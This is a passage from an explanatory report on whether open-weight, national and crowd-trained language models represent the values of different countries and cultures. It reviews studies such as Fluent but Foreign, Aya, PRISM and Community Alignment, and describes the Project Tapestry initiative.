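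The models rated their own descriptions, so a model that judges tone harshly would look critical of everybody. The researchers allowed for this in part by comparing ratings relative to each group's average. They also say they can't tell which part of a model's development caused the differences.

### Separating the model from the language

A Chinese model that supports China when asked in Chinese could be responding to the language alone. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tried to separate the effect of the language from that of the model's country of origin by asking every model the same questions in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. They tested small open models from South Korea, China, Japan and the United States, as well as GPT-4.

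For plain facts, the language of the question mattered more. When the researchers asked Qwen in English for facts about "your country", such as its name or dialling code, 56% of its answers matched the United States and 9% China.

For four East Asian disputes, the model mattered more than the language of the question, but not for every country. The Korean model, Bllossom, took Korea's side in 31 of 48 answers about disputes involving Korea, and the opposing side in only six. Qwen took China's side in 14 of 32 answers about disputes involving China, including six of eight in Korean, five of eight in Chinese, and none of the eight in English. The Japanese model didn't clearly favour Japan in any language. The models are old and the test had only 16 questions in four languages, so these counts are better evidence that model and language both influence the answers than of how large either influence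 is.

Researchers disagree on how much the language of a question affects a model's answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that several studies found political answers varied with the language, while another 2026 study found very few significant differences.

### Seven open models before and after post-training

The closest thing to a matched comparison keeps openness the same and varies the developer. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. It tested both the pretrained version and the finished chat version of each model.

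The models read short invented incidents between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down. The model then had to say which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and order, and kept the 31 scenarios in which models usually gave consistent answers to the two questions. They measured preference as

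log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China ÷ probability of choosing the other country)

A score of zero means no preference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before post-training, which is close to even, and +2.91 afterwards, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. The exception was 01.AI's Yi.

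Since all seven models are open, openness can't explain why they moved in different directions. The pattern is only suggestive, because if each model had been equally likely to move either way, a result at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up strongly favouring China, while the other three finished near neutral or slightly against it. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the models may have had preferences before post-training that a forced choice between two letters didn't bring out.

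A model could also defend China's policy in Tibet and still give a woman in Chengdu the same advice about her marriage as ChatGPT would. This is plausible because DeepSeek's everyday answers resemble GPT-4o's, but none of these studies tested the same models on both political and everyday questions. Didenko and colleagues warn that even their own value scores don't describe the culture of the country where a model was built.

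### Many models, few families

Differences between developers only help if people use models from different developers. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, measured what scientists use by searching 21 million papers for those whose authors had worked with a language model. The most revealing ones are papers that used a single model family, since their authors had to choose. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these papers used an open-weight family, and their choices were concentrated:

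| Open-weight family | Share of open-weight choices |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 50% |
| Llama | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 7% |
| Gemma | 4% |
| Mistral | 2% |
| All others | 18% |

Chinese model families together accounted for 60.5%, partly because researchers at Chinese institutions are more likely to use them. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin estimated that 37% of papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9% of papers with no visible link to China.

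Researchers' choices of closed models were even more concentrated. OpenAI's GPT family appeared in 44% of all papers that used a single model family, and in nearly four-fifths of those that chose a closed one. Open models have therefore given scientists somewhat more variety, but far less than Wikipedia's 300 separately written editions. Qwen, the most popular open family, had the lowest average in the five-country test, though its newest model did better than the older two.

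Scientists aren't typical users, and these figures don't count the adapted copies that companies and governments run. But an adapted copy starts with the values of the model it came from. If thousands of developers each make a small change to Qwen, many may keep most of its defaults without ever examining them.

### What open weights allow

Publishing weights still makes a model's values easier to study. The test of seven models before and after post-training was possible only because the developers had released both versions, and nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do the same with GPT-5 or Claude. Researchers can also keep a copy of an open model and repeat a test years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. Without the training data, however, researchers can show that post-training made Qwen more favourable to China, but not which examples caused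 the change.

Open weights also let people change a model and release their own version. Korean developers made Bllossom from Meta's Llama 3, and its answers favored Korea far more consistently than Llama's did. An experiment by Waight and colleagues with Llama 2 and Chinese state news suggests that a government can use the same freedom to make a model repeat propaganda.

But forking a model takes computing power, skilled people and suitable training data. Someone who uses a downloaded model unchanged gets its developer's values, just as a ChatGPT user does.

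## Do models built for one country represent its values better?

LeCun's third claim is that local adaptation will produce local values. Companies, universities and governments have built many regional models, partly in this hope. People often call state-backed ones sovereign models. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips these projects need. He says sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history".

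So far, the evidence is mostly against the claim that models built for one country represent its values better. A model can write perfect Hindi but fail to identify that many Indians think it rude to pass food with the left hand. It can also accurately describe what most Indians think about divorce without reflecting those views in its advice. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese that found no consistent relationship between how well models handled several languages and how closely their answers matched the World Values Survey.

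### How developers make a regional model

The most expensive method is to train a model from scratch on a large amount of local text, as the Korean company Naver did with HyperClovaX. This lets the developer choose all of the training data. But few languages have enough text for this, so developers usually add a lot of English text, and the model may pick up foreign views from it.

Continuing to pretrain an open-weight model on local text is cheaper than training a new model from scratch. The Thai company SCBX made Typhoon this way from Meta's Llama 3. Further pretraining can add vocabulary, facts and opinions, as Waight and colleagues showed with Chinese state news. But more than 90% of Llama 3's original training text was in English, and Typhoon keeps much of what Llama 3 learned from it.

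The cheapest method is to change only the post-training. India's Sarvam-M, for example, is a model from the French company Mistral, fine-tuned for Hindi and nine other Indian languages. Post-training strongly affects a model's default answers, so it could in principle change the model's values a good deal, though it usually adds little knowledge. Much depends on who wrote the training examples, because a model trained on American answers translated into Hindi learns to give those same answers.

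### Six Indian models and the values of Indians

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six Indian models with six global ones. The Indian models and five of the global ones had 7 to 24 billion parameters, and the sixth global model was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The first test of values placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, using 100 answers to each of the ten questions. No model landed in the same quarter of the map as India, and the United States was closer to India on the map than any Indian model was.

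That comparison comes from questions in English that didn't mention India. With some other prompts, Sarvam-M got closer to India than the United States is, but the Mistral model it came from got closer still. Telling the models to answer as an average person in India moved the global models about 20% closer to India and the Indian models only 6%.

The second test used 94 questions from Pew surveys on which Indians and Americans disagree. The researchers compared each model's probabilities with the answers of both populations and calculated

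lean = (similarity to Indians − similarity to Americans) ÷ (1 − similarity between Indians and Americans)

The lean runs from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian). Suppose the two populations' answers have a similarity of 0.6, and a model's answers have a similarity of 0.5 to the Indian ones and 0.7 to the American ones. The model's lean is then (0.5 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or −0.5.

Sarvam-M's lean was about −0.22, further towards the United States than the Mistral model's. Krutrim-2 and Nanda, two other Indian models, also leaned towards the United States, while the remaining three were nearer to neutral. A neutral score doesn't mean that a model represents Indian values well, since a model that resembled neither population would also get one. No model leaned significantly towards India. When asked in Hindi, two of the Indian models did, but only by 0.07 and 0.04.

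One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 53% said it would be very or somewhat good, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M gave a probability of 98% to "very bad", an answer that only 63% of Americans chose. Still, a closer match isn't always better. Few developers would want a chatbot to recommend military rule because half the population approves of it.

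### Did adaptation at least add local knowledge?

Agarwal and colleagues also ran two tests of practices, meaning what people do and consider polite. The first had multiple-choice questions about customs, such as which Hindu god people worship in the form of a monkey. All 12 models did better on the American questions than on the Indian ones, but the American questions may simply have been easier. It is more informative to compare the adapted models with the global models they came from, on the same questions:

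| Global model → Indian model | Correct on India | Correct on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

There were only 46 questions about India, so a difference of two or three percentage points is about one question. Gajendra clearly got worse, and none of the other models clearly improved. Some of the losses may not reflect lost knowledge, because the researchers compared the Indian models with the global developers' own chat versions, while Indian developers often start from the version before post-training. Gajendra may have scored lower just because its developers were less good at post-training than Meta.

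The other test described a scene and asked whether somebody's behaviour was acceptable. In one scene, Emily passes the salt with her left hand at a friend's house in India. The Mistral model correctly answered that this was not acceptable, but Sarvam-M answered that it was. When the question named only the country, Sarvam-M got 35% of the Indian scenes right, compared with 61% for the Mistral model. Guessing among the three possible answers would get 33%.

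### Writing with an Indian model

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether this matters in use by asking 115 Indians to write about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to email their boss asking for time off. Twenty-four wrote without help, 36 had suggestions from GPT-4o, and 29 from Sarvam-M. The other 26 also used Sarvam-M, but with an instruction that it was helping an Indian user.

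For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. It did better on festivals, usually suggesting Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue.

With the instruction, every first suggestion was Indian, but the descriptions still sounded like a tourist brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". Essays written with Sarvam-M had an average similarity of 0.575 to the unaided essays, compared with 0.559 for GPT-4o, and the instruction raised this only to 0.578. A model can evidently suggest Diwali rather than Christmas to an Indian writer without describing Diwali as an Indian would.

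### Why the Indian models stayed foreign

Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text by Indians about Indian life, especially in pretraining data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction examples and added only a little original Hindi, such as 6,000 how-to articles. A Wikipedia edition that grows by translating English articles similarly adds little about its own readers.

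The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by training a model on better data. Krutrim-2 fits it less easily, because an Indian company appears to have trained the model from scratch, yet it still leaned strongly towards the United States. Its pretraining text could also have been mostly foreign, or post-training could have given it the usual defaults. Abdoli and colleagues cite a study of 5.6 million training examples that also points to the later stages, since explicitly cultural content became much rarer in the data for fine-tuning, alignment and reasoning.

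### Sovereign models in six countries

India might be an unusually hard case, with its many languages and relatively small models. Chae and colleagues tested ten models in the main languages of six countries, using questions from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources. These are some of the scores on local questions:

| Language | Local or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o's score |
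|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85% | 82% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95% | 98% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 72% | 88% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61% | 95% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 46% | 73% |

Of the models built for one country, only the Chinese one beat GPT-4o. Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they have only 8 billion parameters, but neither did better than Llama 3, the same-sized model they are both based on. Llama 3 scored 47% in Thai and 62% in Norwegian.

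Models that local companies had trained themselves showed some home advantage. HyperClovaX did far better in Korean than the large French and Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, the smallest model in the study, matched the 72-billion-parameter version in Chinese. These results fit the idea that models get most of their cultural knowledge from pretraining, but they cover too few companies to be conclusive.

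Fifteen native speakers also rated the models' answers to questions about local customs and their continuations of well-known local novels, without knowing which model wrote what. GPT-4o again came first or close to it for cultural fit. Its answers about Norway scored 5.0 out of 5, while Nordic-Llama3's scored 1.8. The best result for a local model was in Korean storytelling, where HyperClovaX scored 4.7 and GPT-4o 4.3. But each country had only two or three raters, so a one-point change in one person's score could account for that gap.

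None of this measures values directly. Citizenship exams test facts, and fluent writing may seem more culturally appropriate than clumsy writing. Adaptation also made Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Attempts succeeded two to three times as often as with Llama 3.

### Newer models from Japan, Korea and Singapore

Most of the models above are at least two years old, and a better test would use newer models. Yao and colleagues included several current ones when they compared models with the participants in Re3Culture. They tested two Japanese models, two Korean models and Singapore's SEA-LION, which is for Southeast Asian languages. SEA-LION is built on Qwen, and one of the Japanese models is built on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The global models included GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4.

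They also made 22 models by fine-tuning copies of Qwen3.5-27B, each for one country and on one of six cultural datasets. Some datasets contained people's survey answers, others contained machine-written questions and answers about a culture, and one contained replies that people had rated.

On the standard values questionnaire, global, regional and fine-tuned models all did better when asked to answer as a member of the culture. But their answers were still much further from those of the full group of participants than the answers of random subsets of that group were. On the realistic dilemmas, this role-play didn't reliably help. So newer regional models still don't seem to be good substitutes for asking people.

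The models also matched some groups within a culture better than others. When they played members of a culture, their answers tended to be closer to those of people aged 18 to 44 than to older people's. In Singapore they matched Chinese, Malay and Indian participants better than members of smaller groups, such as Eurasians.

### When fine-tuning did help

Zhang, Xu and Zhang showed that fine-tuning on survey answers can bring a model closer to a population, though the models in their experiment lost most of their diversity. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) examined how fine-tuning a model for a few groups affects everyone else.

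They used Poland's Bielik, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B. Each model played 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education, and rated the importance of God from 1 to 10. The researchers measured the distance between the model's ratings and real ones, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the worst possible. The survey had no Polish data, so Slovaks stood in for Poles:

| Model | Distance from Chinese people | From Slovaks | From Americans |
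|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 (United States) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Bielik, a regional model, fitted the Slovak respondents best, but it also fitted the Chinese best and was marginally ahead with the Americans. Its success with the Slovaks may therefore just mean that it was better at simulating different people. Qwen did worst on its own country, China. More than half of Chinese respondents chose 1, the lowest rating, while Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 when simulating them.

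Czolgowski and Iyasele then fine-tuned Bielik on the five groups it represented worst, all of them American. The training examples were those groups' most common answers to other survey questions, excluding questions about religion. Training took less than 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. The average distance for the five groups fell by 16.8%, so what the model learned carried over to a new subject.

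Unfortunately, it seems to have learned to give everyone higher ratings. The distance for Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans in this survey, also fell by about 10%, while the distance for Chinese people rose by about 50%. When the researchers did the same for Qwen with five Chinese groups, the distance rose for four of the five and fell for Americans.

A side effect like Bielik's might not matter for a model that only Poles use, because it doesn't need to role-play elderly Chinese men well. It would matter a great deal in a country with large religious and secular populations, where correcting the model for one group could make it worse for the other. All of this is based on a single question about God, so it is unclear whether the same would hold for other values.

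### Just telling the model where the user is from

If a global model already knows what people in different countries think, a sentence in the prompt might help it represent a country's values better than a national training project would. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic in Egypt and Spanish in Mexico.

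They asked each question in the local language in four ways: with no mention of the country, after "I am from Egypt", with an instruction to answer as if from Egypt, and as a prediction of how someone from Egypt would answer. For each they calculated

gain = distance of the model's plain English answer from local people's answers − distance of its new answer from theirs

A positive gain means the model moved closer to local opinion.

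| Model | Local language only | User states country | Model plays a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language did little or made things worse, which is more evidence that fluency and values are separate. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it worked about as well as role-play. Even so, GPT-5.4's average distance fell only from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. Part of the remaining distance was unavoidable because the models gave one answer per question. If a country splits 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, no single answer can be closer than 0.4.

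The gains were largest where a country's reputation is a good guide to its values, especially on religion. They were small for Britain, Canada and the United States. On trust in institutions, GPT-5.4's answers greatly overstated how trusting Indians are and did not reflect the unusually high trust that people in China report.

Predicting what Egyptians think is a form of cultural knowledge, but chatbot users seldom ask for it. The second column of numbers covers users who write "I am from Egypt" and then ask for advice, and the gains there were much smaller. It isn't obvious that those gains should be larger, since an Egyptian may not want the average Egyptian's opinion.

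Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three small regional models on their home ground. The best results for these models came from different prompts:

- India's Airavata gained 0.023 when the user mentioned being from India, more than GPT-5.4 did. When asked for a prediction it gained 0.031, about the same as Claude, but GPT-5.4 gained 0.093 and Gemini 0.108.
- Russia's YandexGPT gained 0.020 when it played a Russian, slightly more than GPT-5.4 (0.012) or Claude (0.018). Asked for a prediction, it gained less than all four global models.
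- Jais, an Arabic model, gained less than all four global models whenever the prompt mentioned the country. When asked for a prediction, it moved away from local opinion.

These are among the few results in which a regional model beats a leading global one on local values, and the margins are tiny. The scores are also a poor way to compare models, because they measure how far each model moved from its own starting point rather than how close it ended up to Indian opinion. A regional model whose ordinary answers already matched Indian opinion would have little room to improve.

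Airavata's losses to GPT-5.4 could also reflect a general lack of ability, since it has 7 billion parameters and comes from the Llama 2 generation. Agarwal and colleagues had no Indian model of the largest size to test, but they note that companies such as Sarvam in India and Sakana in Japan are working on much bigger models. The fairest test of those models would compare their ordinary advice with that of an equally capable global model, with and without a sentence saying where the user lives.

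## Do models become more pluralistic when people worldwide help to train them?

Developers can ask people from many countries to help train a single model, which is closer to how Wikipedia works than building a separate model for each country. Several projects have tried this since 2022, with contributors from as many as 119 countries, but there is little evidence so far that the resulting models express a wider range of values. The best experiments suggest that contributors, wherever they live, can't teach a model a value by choosing among answers that don't express it.

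### Three volunteer projects

In 2022 an open research collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered to take part, with the most from the United States, according to *BLOOM* (2022). They formed 30 working groups and wrote an ethical charter together. This gave contributors a say in the model's design, but they came largely from one profession.

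*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* found that BLOOM's answers to the World Values Survey were less Western than most models' and varied more between cultures. They were also slightly more likely to conflict with human rights. But the same was true of Qwen's answers, and a single company built Qwen, so worldwide participation in building BLOOM may not be the reason.

OpenAssistant was open to the general public, and more than 13,500 volunteers built its collection of practice conversations (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). Some wrote requests, others replied as if they were the chatbot, and others ranked the replies. They produced most of the collection's 161,443 messages, which are in 35 languages.

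The project was less diverse than its number of languages suggests. Most of the messages were in English or Spanish. The project began among English-speaking programmers, and well-known figures in Spanish machine learning publicised it. As on Wikipedia, a few very active people did much of the work. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26.

Kilcher and colleagues warned that the data were bound to reflect these people's values, and that the most active contributors probably had the most influence. The main tests they reported measured general ability and toxic language, so they provide little evidence of whether that happened.

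The project also merged volunteers' rankings of each set of replies into a single ranking. Suppose somebody is grieving, and six out of ten volunteers prefer a secular reply while four prefer a religious one. The merged ranking puts the secular reply first, and a model trained on it can't learn from it that anybody disagreed.

### Aya reached more of the world

Aya, a project led by the AI company Cohere's research lab, did much better at attracting people outside rich countries. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. They wrote requests and answers in their own languages, corrected existing examples (some machine-translated) and rated each other's work. The project produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages.

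Asian languages accounted for 58.8% of contributions and African languages for 27.4%. Malagasy, spoken in Madagascar, had the most examples, with 14,597. By comparison, Graham and colleagues had found more Wikipedia editors in the Netherlands than in all of Africa.

But many languages in Aya had very few contributors. The median was 15. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote all the examples, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did. One volunteer who misunderstood the format submitted 3,684 examples in English, Somali and Arabic. English attracted 130 contributors, more than any other language, even though the organisers had asked people to concentrate on other languages. English was a second language for 95 of those contributors.

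A model trained on these examples therefore learns one person's idea of a good answer in Zulu. That person might know Zulu culture very well, but can't represent the disagreements among millions of speakers.

Many of the examples also concern facts rather than values. Those printed in the paper include questions about how Igbo people celebrate the new yam festival and about nasi lemak, a Malay rice dish. Such answers are useful, but a model can learn them and still give an Igbo speaker advice about marriage that reflects Californian values.

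The volunteers didn't decide how developers would use their work. The larger Aya Collection combines their examples with 513 million others, mostly produced by translating existing datasets or putting them into templates. Only about one example in 2,500 came from the volunteers, although developers can give such examples extra weight in training. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that developers trained the Aya model on about 199,500 of the volunteers' examples. Speakers of Wolof, a West African language, had contributed enough examples for it to be included in the dataset, but the developers left out all of those examples because Wolof was not one of the languages they were training on.

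Some recent projects invite people to help with other parts of the process. SiliconANGLE's *OpenWALDO launches to build collaborative community for open-source AI* (2026) describes a project launched in August 2026 to build a community-controlled collection of training data. If it works, it could resemble Wikipedia more closely than the earlier projects do, but it is too new to have shown any effect on a model's values. In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues had communities in India evaluate language models in 11 languages. This could reveal problems that developers have missed, but the developers would still have to fix them.

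### Recruiting people instead of waiting for volunteers

Another approach is to recruit people deliberately, so that the most enthusiastic volunteers don't dominate. The best-known example is PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models, often about values and controversial subjects, and to rate the answers. They kept each person's choices separate, so researchers can study disagreement as well as the average. But only 1% of the comparisons were in a language other than English.

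Developers can also ask the public to write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic tried this with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults voted on possible rules for a chatbot and could propose their own. Anthropic turned the rules that had broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and did about as well in language and maths.

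This gave participants more freedom than rating finished answers does, since they could suggest ideas Anthropic hadn't thought of. But they were all American, and requiring broad support tends to remove the rules people disagree on most. OpenAI's later survey about its Model Spec included people from around the world, but the company decided which of their suggestions to adopt.

### Nobody can choose an answer that isn't there

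Most preference data come from people choosing between answers that a model has written. Zhang and colleagues, the mostly Meta team that compared 21 models with people in five countries, argue that this limits what the model can learn. In their example, somebody tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the replies are secular, a religious person can only choose the best secular reply, and training on that choice makes the model better at giving secular comfort.

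To produce the replies, developers usually run a model several times on the same request, with some randomness. Each run is independent of the others, so if a model gives a traditional reply with probability p, then

chance of at least one traditional reply in four = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

If p is 4%, the chance is only 15%. The developer would need 23 replies to raise it above 60%, and few people would read that many before choosing one.

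The real figures were similar. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Zhang and colleagues write that models failed to produce even one such reply in 60% to 80% of cases, though their averages imply 85% for traditional values and 70% for survival values. Making replies more random didn't reliably help, because a model can vary its wording a lot without changing the values it expresses.

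Their solution is to make the replies depend on each other:

1. Instead of running the model four times, the developer asks it to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values".
2. The model writes the replies one after another. Because it has the earlier replies in its input, it is less likely to repeat their point of view.
3. A person reads all four and chooses one.
4. The developer trains the model on these choices in the usual way.

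The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. It greatly increased the share of sets that included the neglected values:

| Values expressed by at least one of four replies | Independent replies | Deliberately different replies |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

The instruction didn't mention tradition, religion or security. Evidently, the models could already express these values but rarely did so by default. Similarly, GPT-4o could answer like a Jordanian, but only when told to.

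### Does a better choice of answers change the model?

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn different values from these replies. They took the opening requests from PRISM and prepared three sets of replies for people to choose between. The first came from running Llama 3.3 repeatedly, the second was PRISM's original set from 21 models, and the third came from asking Llama 3.3 for deliberately different replies.

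GPT-4o simulated a person with one fixed preference, such as always choosing the more traditional reply. The researchers used its choices to adapt two Llama models in four ways, including supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o then judged whether each adapted model's answers or the original model's better expressed the intended value. A score of 50% would mean training had made no difference.

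The fine-tuned models scored close to 50% with the independent replies, even when these came from 21 models, but around 70% to 90% with the deliberately different replies from just one model. A single instruction to give different replies therefore raised scores more than using many developers' models, which mostly express the same values by default.

GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, so a model could have learned what GPT-4o labels as traditional rather than what a religious person would. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels in 86% of test comparisons on the traditional–secular axis and 78% on the survival–self-expression axis. Such a mismatch can't easily explain the gap between the three sets, since the researchers used the same judge for all of them.

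A bigger limitation is that GPT-4o always preferred the same value. Real people disagree with each other, and Yao and colleagues found that they seldom mention values when they explain why they prefer a reply. The experiment shows that preference data can make a model more traditional, but a model that becomes more traditional for everybody isn't more pluralistic.

Still, Bhatia and colleagues also found that preference data changed a model's values when the choices expressed different values.

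### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used their method to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. They paid people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. In each conversation, people first chose among three deliberately different replies and Llama's ordinary one. They then continued the conversation with messages of their own and chose again.

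This is how it compares with PRISM and with HH, an earlier dataset from Anthropic:

| Dataset | People | Comparisons | Not in English | Median comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | Unknown |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | 19 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | 67 |

The number of people in HH is even less impressive than it looks, because most of the choices came from just 28 of them.

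Community Alignment also has 2,582 requests for which at least ten people compared replies. If six of them prefer one reply and four another, a developer can see the split and train a model to reproduce it. With one person per request, as in PRISM, a developer couldn't tell whether a choice was typical. In 44% of the comparisons, people also explained their choices in their own words.

The dataset still covers only five countries, none of them in Africa or the Middle East. Llama also generated the replies, so people choose between the values expressed in its replies when a developer prompts it for variety. In an earlier pilot study with about 200 people per country, participants could describe the reply they wanted if none of the options suited them. This is closer to editing Wikipedia, where someone who dislikes every version of a paragraph can write a new one.

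### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry, the collaboration that LeCun helped start, would involve contributors much earlier, in pretraining. The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026.

AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes a plan in which every participant receives a copy of a shared base model and trains it further on its own data. It can then send back the changes to the model's weights without sharing the data. Reviewers examine these changes, merge the ones they accept and send everyone the improved model, and the cycle repeats. Each participant can also adapt its own copy to local laws, languages and values.

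Letting contributors keep their data on their own systems could attract those who would never put their archives online. A broadcaster, for example, could train a model on decades of recordings without publishing them. The organisers also want to prevent what they call capture, in which someone takes the model away from participants after a change in business strategy. They plan to keep a history of contributions and allow individual ones to be undone, as Wikipedia editors can undo an edit.

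However, a change to a model's weights is a long list of numbers, which the public can't read the way it can read a Wikipedia edit. Reviewers could test the changed model, but they couldn't easily see which opinions it had picked up from private data.

It is also unclear how much the shared model would learn about local values. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) promises that participants' choices about values will "never leak into the shared global base". This protects each community from the others' preferences, but anyone who uses the shared model unchanged would get none of the values that communities added to their own versions. Some local views could still reach the shared model through pretraining, as happened when Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Chinese news.

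The AI Alliance plans to begin with an existing open-weight model and move to its own once it has enough computing power and data. Until then, participants would be modifying a model whose defaults others had set.

So far, the organisers have built much less than they have announced. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* gives this timetable:

| Part of the project | Status |
|---|---|
| Training together without moving data | Tested at four sites in India, Australia and the United States by 1 September 2026 |
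| More sites and further work on cultural values | Planned for September to November 2026 |
| First base model, a small one, and the first local versions | Planned for the end of 2026 |
| A model to compete with the most capable ones | Summer 2027 or later, if there is enough money, data and computing power |

In October, the AI Alliance announced wider collaborations with Vietnam and India. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that when an interviewer asked LeCun when Tapestry would happen, he replied, "It's happening now". But his examples were national models from Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India, not models that countries trained together.

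The first tests showed that sites in different countries can train a model by exchanging only its weights. But the Indian site had more computing power and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished processing its data first and merged only a couple of the other site's updates. When the organisers halved the number of merges but kept the total amount of training the same, the result was about a third worse. Countries with slower computers could therefore have less influence on the shared model, even if they had equal votes on its governing board.

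Further pretraining on culturally specific text changed the model's answers to values surveys, but didn't significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. This fits the weak link that Didenko and colleagues reported between models' questionnaire answers and their free-text replies. It also suggests that the positions of Tapestry's local models on the Inglehart–Welzel map may not show how they behave in open-ended use. To its credit, the AI Alliance published this disappointing result and made it one of the main problems to work on in the next stage.

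### Contributors, choices and the people who combine them

The range of replies people can choose from seems to matter most for preference data. In a perfectly representative group of 100 people, 60 might want secular replies and 40 religious ones. If a model offers them only secular replies, changing who is in the group won't add religious replies to the data.

If both kinds of reply are available, the outcome depends on how the developer combines people's choices. A developer who trains one model to please the majority will probably get secular replies nearly every time. Liu and colleagues found that models often exaggerate the larger group's share of the training examples, so the 40 could have much less than 40% of the influence. A developer who kept the two groups' choices separate could train a model to offer both kinds of reply, or to give each user the kind they prefer.

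Who contributes matters once the other two conditions are met. Even then, recruiting in more countries may not be enough, because most of the disagreement Zhang and colleagues found was within countries. Adding older, religious or rural Americans to a group of young male programmers might change a model more than adding young male programmers from Brazil.

Who contributes matters much more when contributors write the answers themselves, as in Aya, because they then decide which answers are available. A Malagasy speaker can describe a custom that no existing model would have mentioned. This is the best argument for projects that resemble Wikipedia, but it holds only if each language has more than one writer.

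Researchers could use Community Alignment to test this ranking directly. They could train eight copies of one model, using either Americans' choices alone or an equal number from all five countries, either ordinary or deliberately different replies, and choices either merged or kept separate by group. Comparing the everyday advice these models give would show how much each decision matters. If the ranking is right, adding the other four countries should change little when the replies are ordinary and the choices are merged.

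## What can AI developers learn from the encyclopedias, and where does the comparison fail?

A developer that has collected conflicting views from many countries still has to decide what users will see. It can follow Wikipedia's model of one shared article that attributes each view to those who hold it, or its model of separate editions that nobody has to reconcile.

### One article or separate editions?

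Under the one-article plan, a model gives everyone much the same answer, which sets out the main views and who holds them. This approach, called Overton pluralism, helps people come across views they wouldn't have looked for. But somebody has to decide how much space each view deserves, and equal space creates a false balance when the evidence clearly favours one side.

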